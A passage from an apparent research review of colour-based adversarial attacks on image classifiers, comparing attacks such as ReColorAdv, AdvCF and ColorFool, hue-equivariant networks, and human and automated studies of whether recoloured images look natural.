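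These simpler maps can also reverse shading and draw bands across smooth surfaces, because the bound doesn't prevent a single-channel function from folding. The tone curves in AdvCF can't fold, and they reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 7.1% accuracy, but they could move colours much further than these maps could. Both attacks show that a standard network can fail under a fairly simple global rule. Laidlaw and Feizi didn't test the single-channel functions on adversarially trained networks, where the full map's extra flexibility might matter more.

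## Whether the failures come from hue, lightness or unfamiliar colours

Suppose a hue shift turns an orange fox green and a classifier labels it a lizard. The network may rely on hue, having learned that foxes are orange and that green animals are usually reptiles. The shift may also have changed lightness, so that the fox no longer stands out from the grass. Or the colour may be unfamiliar. If the network learned to detect fur and ears in orange, brown and grey, its detectors may respond weakly to the same features in green.

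If the attacks succeed because the network uses hue to choose the label, the wrong labels should tend to be classes that share the new colour. If they succeed because they change lightness, they should also work on a network that takes only greyscale images. If they succeed because the colours are unfamiliar, accuracy should recover once the network can apply its shape detectors in other hues, even in a task where it still needs colour to choose the label. All three explanations could be true at once, and different attacks may succeed for different reasons.

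### Attacking a network that sees only grey

ReColorAdv can succeed even when the classifier receives no colour information. Laidlaw and Feizi trained CIFAR-10 networks that convert every image to greyscale before classifying it, then ran the attack with the conversion in place. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 300 steps.

| Network | Original images | ReColorAdv in CIELUV | ReColorAdv in RGB |
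|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, normal training | 92.2 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Greyscale, normal training | 88.3 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Colour, trained on ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 | 43.5 |
| Greyscale, trained on ReColorAdv | 85.8 | 38.9 | 40.8 |

Converting to greyscale lowered the normally trained network's accuracy on the original images by 4 points and gave it almost no protection. Among the networks trained on ReColorAdv, the greyscale one did worse than the colour one. If hue were the main weakness, removing it should have helped.

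The attack still works after conversion to greyscale because each new colour depends on all three old channels. With the usual greyscale weights, 0.3r + 0.59g + 0.11b, the red car (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a dark green hedge (0.1, 0.45, 0.1) both become about 0.31. ReColorAdv in RGB can raise every channel of the red by 0.1 and lower every channel of the green by 0.1. The grey values are then 0.41 and 0.21, so a new outline appears in the greyscale picture. Within the same limits, the attack can also erase an outline between two greys that differ by up to 0.2. A tone curve applied to the greyscale picture could not separate the car from the hedge, because it gives equal greys the same new value.

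Changes in lightness are therefore enough to fool a CIFAR-10 network. When ReColorAdv attacks a colour network, it can also change chroma, and the accuracy figures don't separate the effects of the two.

### Removing colour after the attack

Zhao and colleagues built adversarial images against Inception-v3, which takes colour input, and converted them to greyscale only after the attack. They then counted how many of the images that fooled ResNet-50 in colour still fooled it in greyscale. The four colour attacks (AdvCF, ColorFool, cAdv and ReColorAdv) were more vulnerable to this conversion than the additive attacks. ReColorAdv kept the most successes of the four.

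Greyscale conversion can cancel a tint almost completely. If a tone curve raises a pixel's red by 0.2 and lowers its green by 0.1, the grey value changes by only 0.06 − 0.059, or about 0.001. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ReColorAdv's images survived better because the attack relies more on brightness than on colour. Its bound in this test allowed for this, since it was three times the original and let lightness change by up to 18 units out of 100.

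Some of the misclassifications that remained after greyscale conversion may have had little to do with the attack. ResNet-50 was trained on colour photographs, and greyscale conversion alone causes errors in such networks.

Laidlaw and Feizi's greyscale experiment tests greyscale as a defence, because the attacker optimises against the conversion. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment the attacker doesn't know about the conversion, so the result indicates how much a finished adversarial image depends on colour. An attack that does badly in Zhao and colleagues' experiment could still defeat a greyscale network if the attacker optimised for one.

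### Fixed colour changes on ImageNet

De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect of colour without an attack. They applied the same colour changes to each of 49,101 ImageNet photographs and tested networks trained on ordinary images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet and for EfficientNet-B7, a more accurate network also trained on unlabelled photographs.

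| Change | Effect on the picture | ResNet | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.3 | 86.8 |
| LAB, a set to 0 | Loses the red–green difference | 72.0 | 83.8 |
| LAB, b set to 0 | Loses the blue–yellow difference | 69.8 | 82.9 |
| HSV, hue set to 0 | Turns every colour to red | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| HSV, saturation set to 0 | Turns grey | 67.4 | 80.9 |
| YCbCr, Cb set to 0 | Gains a yellow tint | 57.9 | 81.5 |
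| YCbCr, Cr set to 0 | Gains a cyan tint | 39.4 | 78.9 |
| Red and green channels set to 0 | Keeps only blue | 18.6 | 63.2 |

The two LAB changes are the best test of colour by itself, because they leave the lightness coordinate unchanged. They lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 6.3 and 8.5 points, so colour affects its predictions, though not very much.

The HSV changes are harder to interpret because they also alter perceived lightness. But turning everything red reduced the ResNet's accuracy about as much as removing colour, and five of the six standard networks scored slightly higher on the red pictures than on the grey ones. On average, a misleading hue reduced accuracy no more than removing hue did.

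The wrong labels did depend on the colour, however. De and Pedersen report that networks shown the reddened pictures tended to choose classes such as meat market, pomegranate and red wine. When only the blue channel was left, they chose jellyfish and other underwater classes, or night scenes. This is the most direct evidence that networks use hue as a cue. Darkness may explain the night scenes as much as hue does, since white becomes pure blue, which has 7% of white's luminance.

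Strong tints did far more damage than the loss of colour. The cyan tint lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 39 points, while converting the pictures to greyscale lowered it by 11. Part of the difference may come from clipping, because many of the tinted colours don't exist in RGB and their lightness changes in the conversion. But Hu and Shi's strongly coloured flat overlays also did much more harm than their neutral ones, which did little, even though all the overlays reduced contrast equally. Missing hue cues can't explain the extra damage, since a greyscale picture has none. The tint must either mislead the network or push the picture too far from anything in its training data.

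The EfficientNet lost only 8 points to the cyan tint, about a fifth of the ResNet's loss, and 6 points on grey pictures, a little over half the ResNet's. Better training or a larger network seems to remove most of the loss from unusual tints, though some dependence on colour remains.

### Networks that reuse their filters in other hues

A convolutional network detects shapes with filters, small patterns of weights that it slides across the image. A filter trained to detect the edge of a red petal may miss the same edge in blue. Lengyel and colleagues designed a layer that makes three copies of each filter, rotated by 0, 120 and 240 degrees of hue, and stores their responses in three separate slots. If the image's hue rotates by 120 degrees, the responses shift by one slot but otherwise stay the same. This property, called equivariance, differs from invariance, in which the response doesn't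 change at all and the information about hue is lost.

A hue shift of 120 degrees is easy to build in because it only reorders the channels, from (r, g, b) to (b, r, g). Other angles can produce values outside the RGB range. In Lengyel and colleagues' version, for example, a 180-degree shift turns pure red into (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), where the red value is negative. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the layer is therefore only approximately equivariant when the number of filter copies is other than three. Their own design transforms the image instead of the filters.

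Lengyel and colleagues tested their layers on eight datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, again averaged over a full circle of hue shifts. The equivariant networks use these layers in their first two stages, then combine the three slots and continue as ordinary networks.

| Dataset | Ordinary, original images | Ordinary, shifted | Equivariant, shifted | Ordinary with colour jitter, shifted |
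|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 66.8 | 13.4 | 33.3 | 68.4 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 69.9 | 37.6 | 51.1 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3 | 47.0 | 62.1 | 69.1 |
| Caltech-101 | 71.6 | 51.1 | 64.5 | 73.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 76.5 | 55.6 | 68.2 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet | 69.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 67.1 |
| STL-10 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 77.8 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 85.3 | 91.4 | 92.9 |

Trained without recoloured images, the equivariant layers recovered between 37% (Flowers-102) and 73% (CIFAR-10) of the accuracy that the ordinary network lost under hue shifts. On the original images, they matched or slightly exceeded the ordinary network's accuracy, except on Caltech-101, where they were 0.1 points lower. On Flowers-102, their accuracy peaked at shifts of −120, 0 and 120 degrees, the angles built into the filters.

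These results can't fully separate the effect of hue cues from that of unfamiliar colours. The new layers let the network find familiar shapes in other hues, but combining the slots also makes it harder for later layers to use hue. Colour jitter has a similar ambiguity, because it both shows the network new colours and teaches it to ignore hue.

Lengyel and colleagues' test with red, green and blue digits separates these explanations better, because each label depends on both digit and colour. Some of the 30 classes had far fewer training images than others. An equivariant network scored 91.4%, about 20 points more than an ordinary one, with the largest gains in the rare classes. It must have applied shapes learned in one colour to digits in another, since it could not have made these gains by ignoring hue. The ordinary network did this poorly. Unfamiliar colours are therefore a source of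 error in their own right, at least for simple shapes and few training images.

Removing hue information entirely lowers accuracy on the original images. On ImageNet, a network with a colour-invariant first layer lost only about 1 point to hue shifts, from 65.8% to 64.6%, but its accuracy on the original images was 4 points below the ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10, it scored just 75.3% on the original images.

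### Where colour identifies the class

Hue shifts did the most damage on Flowers-102, where many classes have a characteristic colour, and the least on CIFAR-10, where few do. De and Pedersen cite experiments by Buhrmester and colleagues in which colour mattered most for wild animals, such as deer, foxes, rabbits and beavers, and for landscapes and deserts.

Networks also use colour where it has little to do with the label. The labels in Stanford Cars are makes and models, which a car's paint rarely reveals, yet the ordinary network lost 21 points of accuracy to hue shifts. Training with colour jitter raised accuracy on the original photographs from 76.5% to 80.6%, so sensitivity to hue had hurt the network even without recolouring. It had probably learned accidental links between car models and colours from a small training set. But on CIFAR-100, jitter lowered accuracy on the original images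 by 2 points, which suggests that hue was somewhat useful there.

Lengyel and colleagues varied how useful colour was by giving each of ten digits its own typical hue and changing how widely the hues of individual images spread around it. With a narrow spread, hue almost identified the digit, and the network that kept hue information did best. Once the standard deviation reached 48 degrees, a version that discarded most of that information did better than it. Whether using hue is a mistake depends on the task. De and Pedersen note that a system for detecting plant disease has to be sensitive to small colour changes, while sensitivity to colour can make a system that analyses faces unfair.

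### Saturation, lightness and separately coloured objects

Saturation and lightness are harder to build into a network than hue, because they have end points. If a shift pushes several saturations to the maximum, shifting them back can't restore the differences between them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* by placing each value on a circle. An angle θ stands for a saturation of (c/2) sin θ, measured from the middle of a range of width c. A shift moves the angle round the circle, so it never reaches an end and can always be undone. When they lowered the saturation of an image by 0.75 and raised it again, the average error was 8.65 levels out of 255 with the 2024 design and practically zero with the new one.

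They also tested ordinary ResNets on six photograph collections, with saturation or lightness reduced by 0.5. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Saturation reduced | Lightness reduced |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.7 | 36.8 |
| STL-10 | 30.3 | 56.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 37.3 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.6 | 69.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 56.3 | 73.9 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 57.9 | 80.6 |

Lightness changes caused more errors than saturation changes on every dataset, but the comparison is unfair. Subtracting 0.5 from lightness, on a scale of 0 to 1, turns every pixel in the darker half of the scale black, which destroys shapes as well as shading. The same reduction in saturation turns many colours grey but keeps most outlines.

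A network with built-in lightness equivariance lowered the CIFAR-10 error under reduced lightness from 36.8% to 25.3%. Colour jitter raised the error to 63.6%, although it helped on the other five datasets.

In photographs taken under different lighting, lightness equivariance helped most in low light. An ordinary ResNet-18 misclassified 8.3% of photographs of toys in medium light, 37.7% in low light and 33.9% in bright light. The best lightness-equivariant network misclassified 5.7%, 11.1% and 24.3%, respectively.

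Which component of colour matters most depends on how the training and test images differ. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue from five hospitals, whose equipment and procedures give the slides different colours. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 28.9%. Versions built to be equivariant to hue, lightness and saturation had error rates of 27.5%, 21.9% and 12.1% respectively. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to uneven saturation in the dataset. No attacker chose these colours, and the correct labels were the same throughout, so the result fits well with the explanation that unfamiliar colours cause the failures.

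Recolouring a whole scene can cause more errors than recolouring its parts separately, even though it preserves more of the relations between colours. On computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, an ordinary ResNet-44 made no errors with familiar hues. It misclassified 51% of scenes when a new hue shift applied to the whole image and 27% when the hues changed locally. An equivariant network with four hue steps made no errors in either case. For saturation, the ordinary network's error rate was almost the same whether the whole scene changed (41.4%) or its parts changed separately (42.2%).

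### Measurements from 2026

Ordinary convolutional networks still depend on colour about as much as they did in 2021. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet and found that greyscale conversion lowered its accuracy from 73.9% to 62.4%, close to the 11-point loss that De and Pedersen measured. Rotating the hue of the whole image by some angles also lowered accuracy sharply.

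Kihara and colleagues then trained a second ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had been trained without colour. This teacher network used recordings of the ImageNet pictures made with an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness and so picks out edges. The student was still trained on ordinary colour photographs and their correct labels. Its accuracy stayed nearly level at every hue angle, and greyscale conversion lowered it from 69.7% to 64.6%. It was less accurate than the ordinary network on the original colour pictures but more accurate on greyscale ones. When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, it also classified them by shape more often, although Kihara and colleagues caution that such a preference doesn't prove a network relies on shape alone.

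The student still loses 5 points, which suggests that colour helps even a network that relies more on edges. The student's accuracy at each hue angle is an average over many images, so it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who picks the angle separately for each image.

These results come from convolutional networks and may not hold for vision transformers or for vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together. In the 2026 chest X-ray test, changing the colour scheme reversed many of the vision-language models' answers. But scientific colour schemes can change lightness and contrast as well as hue, so that test can't separate the three explanations.

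## Whether people find the recoloured images natural

Papers on recolouring attacks often call their images "natural" or "imperceptible" without separating four judgements: whether a viewer can recognise the object, whether the picture looks like an unedited photograph, whether it is good enough to use, and whether a viewer could tell it from the original. For example, anyone can recognise a pink elephant, but few people would think a photograph of one was unedited.

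### Four standards

| Standard | Question for the viewer | A picture that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | What does this picture show? | One so dark that a cat could be a dog |
| Looks unedited | Has someone altered this picture? | A pink elephant |
| Acceptable | Would you share this picture? | An unedited photograph with a sickly yellow cast from indoor lamps |
| Same as the original | Are these two pictures identical? | A grey car turned a plausible blue |

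A recoloured picture can meet one standard of naturalness and fail another. A black-and-white portrait may be attractive even though it is obviously edited, and a grey car recoloured blue will look unedited to anyone who hasn't seen the original. Being indistinguishable from the original is the strictest standard, because a picture that meets it also looks as unedited and as acceptable as the original.

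Hosseini and Poovendran claimed only that people could still recognise the objects in their hue-shifted images. Laidlaw and Feizi aimed for the strictest standard with ReColorAdv. They say its bound and smoothness constraint are meant to ensure that nobody can tell the new image from the original. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues claimed that ColorFool's images look natural (that is, unedited) despite large colour changes. Zhao and colleagues made a similar claim for AdvCF, whose images they call "distinguishable yet non-suspicious", but their user study tested which images people would rather share.

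Laidlaw and Feizi use "imperceptible" for a change that people can't see, while Fazlija and colleagues use it for an image that looks no more edited than real photographs from the same collection. ImageNet contains many old, small and badly lit photographs, so an attacked image can have those faults too and still count as imperceptible by the second definition.

### Recruiting and checking the raters

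SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues' framework, tests whether images look unedited. They recruited raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only desktop users who said they spoke fluent English and were not colour-blind. Each candidate then had to get all five items right in a colour-blindness test, which hides digits among coloured dots and includes one image with no digit.

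Volunteers then took a comprehension check with six pairs of pictures, each containing a real photograph and an edited one. They had to pick the edited picture in at least five pairs. Fazlija and colleagues made the edits by hand in a photo editor so that the check wouldn't train people to spot the style of a particular attack.

For the experiment on the random HSV shift, 128 people were invited. The colour test removed 17, the comprehension check 16 and later attention checks 5. Another 16 left early or had technical problems, which left 74 raters. Some of those who failed the colour test were probably careless rather than colour-blind, since many people never chose the option for seeing no digit.

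Each rater judged 106 images, one at a time: 50 real photographs, 50 attacked ones and 6 attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted pictures, and the other three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two of the six was excluded. The scale had five points:

- −2: definitely modified
- −1: probably modified
- 0: unsure
- +1: probably real
- +2: definitely real

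Raters rarely saw both versions of a picture, because the program drew the 50 real photographs at random from 2,966. A rater would have seen fewer than one such pair on average.

These raters were looking for edits, so they were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling through holiday photographs. The study's advertisement read "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and the instructions told people to mark consistent but unnatural colouring as modified. They spent about six seconds on each image.

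The comprehension check also removed people who are bad at spotting edits, but this seems to have had little effect on the ratings. In a later experiment on cAdv, Fazlija and colleagues added back seven people who had got only four pairs right, and the average rating of the attacked images rose only from −1.67 to −1.65.

### Testing for sameness

An ordinary significance test can show that ratings of the original and recoloured images differ, but not that they are the same. If five people rated ten pictures each, the test could easily miss a large difference. Treating a non-significant result as proof that the recoloured images look natural would therefore favour attacks tested in small studies.

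Fazlija and colleagues therefore used equivalence testing, which starts by assuming that the ratings do differ by more than a chosen margin. Let Δ be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of attacked ones. With a margin of 0.2 points, the attack passes only if the data rule out both of these possibilities:

- Δ < −0.2, meaning that the attacked images look more real than the real ones by more than the margin
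- Δ > 0.2, meaning that the real images look more real by more than the margin

To choose the margin, they drew 50 million random panels of 50 raters from each of their first three experiments. In the HSV experiment, the average rating of real photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 across the panels, compared with 0.92 for all 74 raters, so the choice of raters alone can move an average by nearly 0.2. This is a fairly generous margin for Δ, because the same people rate both kinds of image and a suspicious rater lowers both averages.

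The statistical model also accounts for different people rating different pictures. Otherwise, a few raters who happened to get unusually obvious edits could distort the result.

### How the random HSV shift did

The 74 raters gave the hue-shifted images an average score of −1.063, close to "probably modified", and the real photographs an average of 0.921. The gap of 1.98 is about ten times the margin.

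The p-value for the possibility that Δ > 0.2 was 1.000, so a test in the opposite direction would easily have shown a gap larger than 0.2. Failing the equivalence test does not by itself prove that the images look different.

Fazlija and colleagues ran the same experiment on five other attacks. Two of them, cAdv and Natural Color Fool, recolour separate regions of an image. Natural Color Fool takes its new colours from those typical of similar regions in a large photograph collection. The other three attacks redraw parts of the image using diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

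| Attack | Method | Raters | Success rate | Attacked images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random HSV shift | One colour rule | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
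| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

None of the six attacks came close to passing. People rated the random HSV shift, the oldest and simplest attack, as more natural than both region-based colour attacks, even though those were designed to produce more plausible colours.

Fazlija and colleagues describe the hue-shifted images as subtly greyish. cAdv left distinct patches of colour, and Natural Color Fool often put strong colours across the whole picture. The greyish look suggests that many of the successful shifts lowered saturation. This would have made the hue shift less obvious, since a new hue is hard to see in a nearly grey object.

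However, raters saw only images that had fooled the classifier, so each attack was rated on a different set of pictures. The random HSV shift succeeded on about 420 photographs and Natural Color Fool on about 2,700, including many on which the HSV shift failed. Photographs that are easier to attack may need less drastic recolouring. Comparing only the pictures on which every attack succeeded would be fairer.

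The average rating of real photographs also varied between experiments. AdvPP's more convincing images made raters less sure about the real photographs, so the gap between the two ratings is a better measure than the rating of attacked images alone.

These averages describe each attack's typical image. An attacker who needs only one convincing picture could make hundreds and choose the best by eye, and some hue shifts give plausible results, such as turning a red car blue. SCOOTER's result shows that hue-shifted images don't generally look unedited, but some still may.

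### Why the attack succeeded so rarely

The 2018 search fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on about 94% of the images the network had labelled correctly, compared with 14.2% in the SCOOTER experiment. Fazlija and colleagues state in their appendix that they allowed 1,000 trials per image, the same as in 2018, so the number of trials does not explain the difference.

They targeted an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained to resist additive changes of up to 4/255. Hue attacks had fooled networks with this kind of training much more often on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the training probably didn't provide most of the protection.

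The choice of photographs probably mattered more. Fazlija and colleagues started with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and kept the 39,394 that show exactly one ImageNet object. From almost every class, they took the five images that the robust network had labelled correctly with the most confidence. They then removed pictures with watermarks, filters or other signs of editing, added replacements where needed, and kept about three per class.

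The resulting photographs are easy for other networks too. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 98.9% of them correctly. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues chose their ImageNet photographs at random, and their ResNet-50 labelled only 72.6% correctly. Their 88.9% success rate for the HSV attack includes label changes on photographs the network had already mislabelled, which are often borderline cases.

Removing pictures with several objects also made the attack harder. A photograph of a skier on a mountain could fit two ImageNet classes, "ski" and "alp". If recolouring switches the label from one to the other, the attack hasn't succeeded, because both labels are right.

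The two versions of the attack may also differ. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues describe the hue and saturation shifts as random numbers between 0 and 1, and don't mention the saturation interval that widens from trial to trial. If they didn't use it, their search would have tried much more vivid colours from the start.

Attacking an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same 2,966 photographs would show how much protection came from the network and how much from the pictures. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that attacks may need to make more obvious changes to fool robust networks, so images made to fool an ordinary network might be rated as more natural than the ones in this study.

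### GPT-4o as a rater

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could rate a full set of 2,966 attacked images for about $5. They gave it one image at a time, with a version of the instructions written for human raters.

GPT-4o rated real photographs much more confidently than people did, with an average rating of 1.81. Its average ratings were −0.91 for the hue-shifted images, −1.41 for cAdv and −1.50 for Natural Color Fool, the same order as in the human ratings. It rated 89% of the hue-shifted images negatively and 96% of the real photographs positively.

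GPT-4o was less reliable on images with few strange colours. AdvPP, for example, mainly sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds. GPT-4o gave its images an average of 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, whereas people gave them −0.52. GPT-4o could therefore serve as a cheap first check for obvious recolouring, but a good rating from it would not show that people find an image natural.

### Automatic quality scores

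Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues used NIMA, a model that predicts how people rate photographs, to support their claim that ColorFool's images look natural. In their ImageNet tests against ResNet50, the original photographs scored 5.23, ColorFool's images 5.24 and images from the random HSV shift 4.80.

Other results in the same comparison cast doubt on this evidence. ColorFool without its colour limits for people, sky, plants and water also scored 5.24, although Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues describe that version's colours as unrealistic. On CIFAR-10, the randomly hue-shifted images scored 5.01, higher than the originals' 4.91. NIMA seems largely insensitive to whether a photograph's colours are plausible, though it may measure whether the photograph is attractive.

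Fazlija and colleagues tried eight other automatic measures on their six attacks. For each measure, they gave the best attack five points and the worst none, then added up the points. Natural Color Fool came first with 31 out of 40, although human raters had rated it lowest. AdvPP, which people rated highest, came fifth with 17.

One reason may be that most of these measures compare whole collections of images. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares the average and spread of image features in two collections, and its usual estimate is too high when a collection is small. Natural Color Fool, with about 2,700 successful images, had the lowest distance (147), while AdvPP, with about 240, had the highest (1,865). The distance probably depended partly on how often each attack succeeded, regardless of how its images looked.

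Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 measures that compare each attacked image with its original, and these were poor guides to whether a picture looks edited. For hue-shifted images, the best measure, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean both ranked the images in the same order. The best correlation was 0.17 for cAdv and 0.15 for Natural Color Fool.

### Which image people would share

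Zhao and colleagues compared AdvCF with ReColorAdv, cAdv and ColorFool in a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw an original photograph with two attacked versions below it. They had to imagine sharing a picture on social media such as Facebook and choose the version they found more visually acceptable.

The study used the 222 photographs on which all four attacks had fooled at least one network other than the one used to build the images. Zhao and colleagues included control questions in which the two attacked versions were identical, and used the answers to pick the ten most reliable workers for each photograph. They kept only those workers' judgements, which left 262 of the 346 workers in the results. The table shows the percentage of times workers chose the attack in each row over the attack in each column.

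| Chosen attack | Over ReColorAdv | Over cAdv | Over ColorFool | Over AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 55.7 | – | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| ReColorAdv | – | 44.3 | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| AdvCF | 32.9 | 32.0 | 60.1 | – |
| ColorFool | 30.3 | 26.0 | – | 39.9 |

Workers preferred ReColorAdv to AdvCF about two to one. ColorFool lost every comparison, despite its high NIMA scores. Zhao and colleagues found that ColorFool often gave unrealistic colours to objects outside its four protected categories, and that errors in locating the protected regions left visible flaws. AdvCF did better against cAdv when its colours suited the scene, and worse when it gave familiar objects the wrong colour.

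ReColorAdv used the looser bound of 0.18, so its images fooled unseen networks about as often as AdvCF's (36.8% against 35.8% for ResNet-50). The comparison therefore shows which attack people prefer when both transfer about equally well. With the original bound, ReColorAdv's images would probably have stayed closer to the originals and looked even better, but they would have fooled unseen networks much less often.

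Zhao and colleagues attribute ReColorAdv's good result to tighter limits on colour than on lightness, which made its images look like faded photographs. However, if Laidlaw and Feizi's rescaling formula is right, the limits on colour were looser than those on lightness.

The study can't show whether any of the images are acceptable in absolute terms, because workers had to choose one of two attacked pictures even if they would have shared neither, and they could not choose the original. Seeing the original may also have led them to pick the picture closer to it, although Zhao and colleagues argue that viewers normally see such images without the original.

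cAdv's results illustrate the difference between a preference and a pass. It won all three of its comparisons in this study, but SCOOTER's raters placed its images close to "definitely modified". The two studies used different target networks and settings, so some of the difference may lie in the images. But even with the same images, an attack could beat its rivals while still looking edited.

### Measuring distance from the original

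Laidlaw and Feizi measured how visible ReColorAdv's changes are with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares a neural network's internal responses to two images. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues later used, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run both images through the same network and record the outputs of its layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, with several channels at each one.
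2. At every position, treat the channel outputs as a list of numbers and scale the list to length 1.
3. Divide the numbers by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the numbers for each image into one long list, φ(x). The LPIPS distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists, ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels, and at one position their outputs are (3, 4) for the original image and (4, 3) for the recoloured one. Scaling these to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 0.28 apart. If recolouring had instead doubled both outputs to (6, 8), scaling would have given (0.6, 0.8) again, and that position would have added nothing to the distance.

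Laidlaw and Feizi combined ReColorAdv with an additive attack and varied the limits of both. Adding small pixel changes greatly increased the classifier's error rate, while LPIPS distance rose only slightly and sometimes fell. Combining the two attacks always gave the lowest LPIPS distance for a given error rate.

Combining the attacks can reduce the distance. Small pixel changes may bring the margin loss to zero sooner, so the colours don't have to change as much.

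The finding depends on how well LPIPS matches human perception. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk in 2020, using ReColorAdv and six other attacks. They showed people an original and an attacked image for one second each, in random order, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them. People said whether the two images were the same or different. When the images were identical, people answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

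Each attack had a small, medium and large limit. The correlation between the average LPIPS distance and the share of "different" answers was 0.94. This supports using LPIPS to compare attacks and limits by how noticeable they are beside the original. It is much weaker evidence about individual pictures, because averaging hides the variation between them. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures, including LPIPS, with ratings of single images, and none did better than 0.17 for cAdv.

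### ReColorAdv at its original limit

SCOOTER did not include ReColorAdv, and Zhao and colleagues tested it only with a bound three times the original. The same-or-different study comes closest to directly testing Laidlaw and Feizi's claim. The medium bound in its code is 0.06, so it may well have covered the original setting.

Laidlaw and colleagues report about 1,000 answers for each attack at each limit, though their stated total of 14,000 works out to nearer 670. Either number is enough to estimate, to within a few percentage points, how often people notice a change. But the study was meant to compare attacks and to check LPIPS. To show that people can't see ReColorAdv's changes, it would have needed an equivalence test against the 4.1% rate at which people called identical pairs "different".

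The study also can't show whether ReColorAdv's images look unedited to someone who hasn't seen the originals. People may notice that a wall has changed colour between two pictures and still find both pictures believable. No adequately powered study appears to have addressed that question at the original bound.
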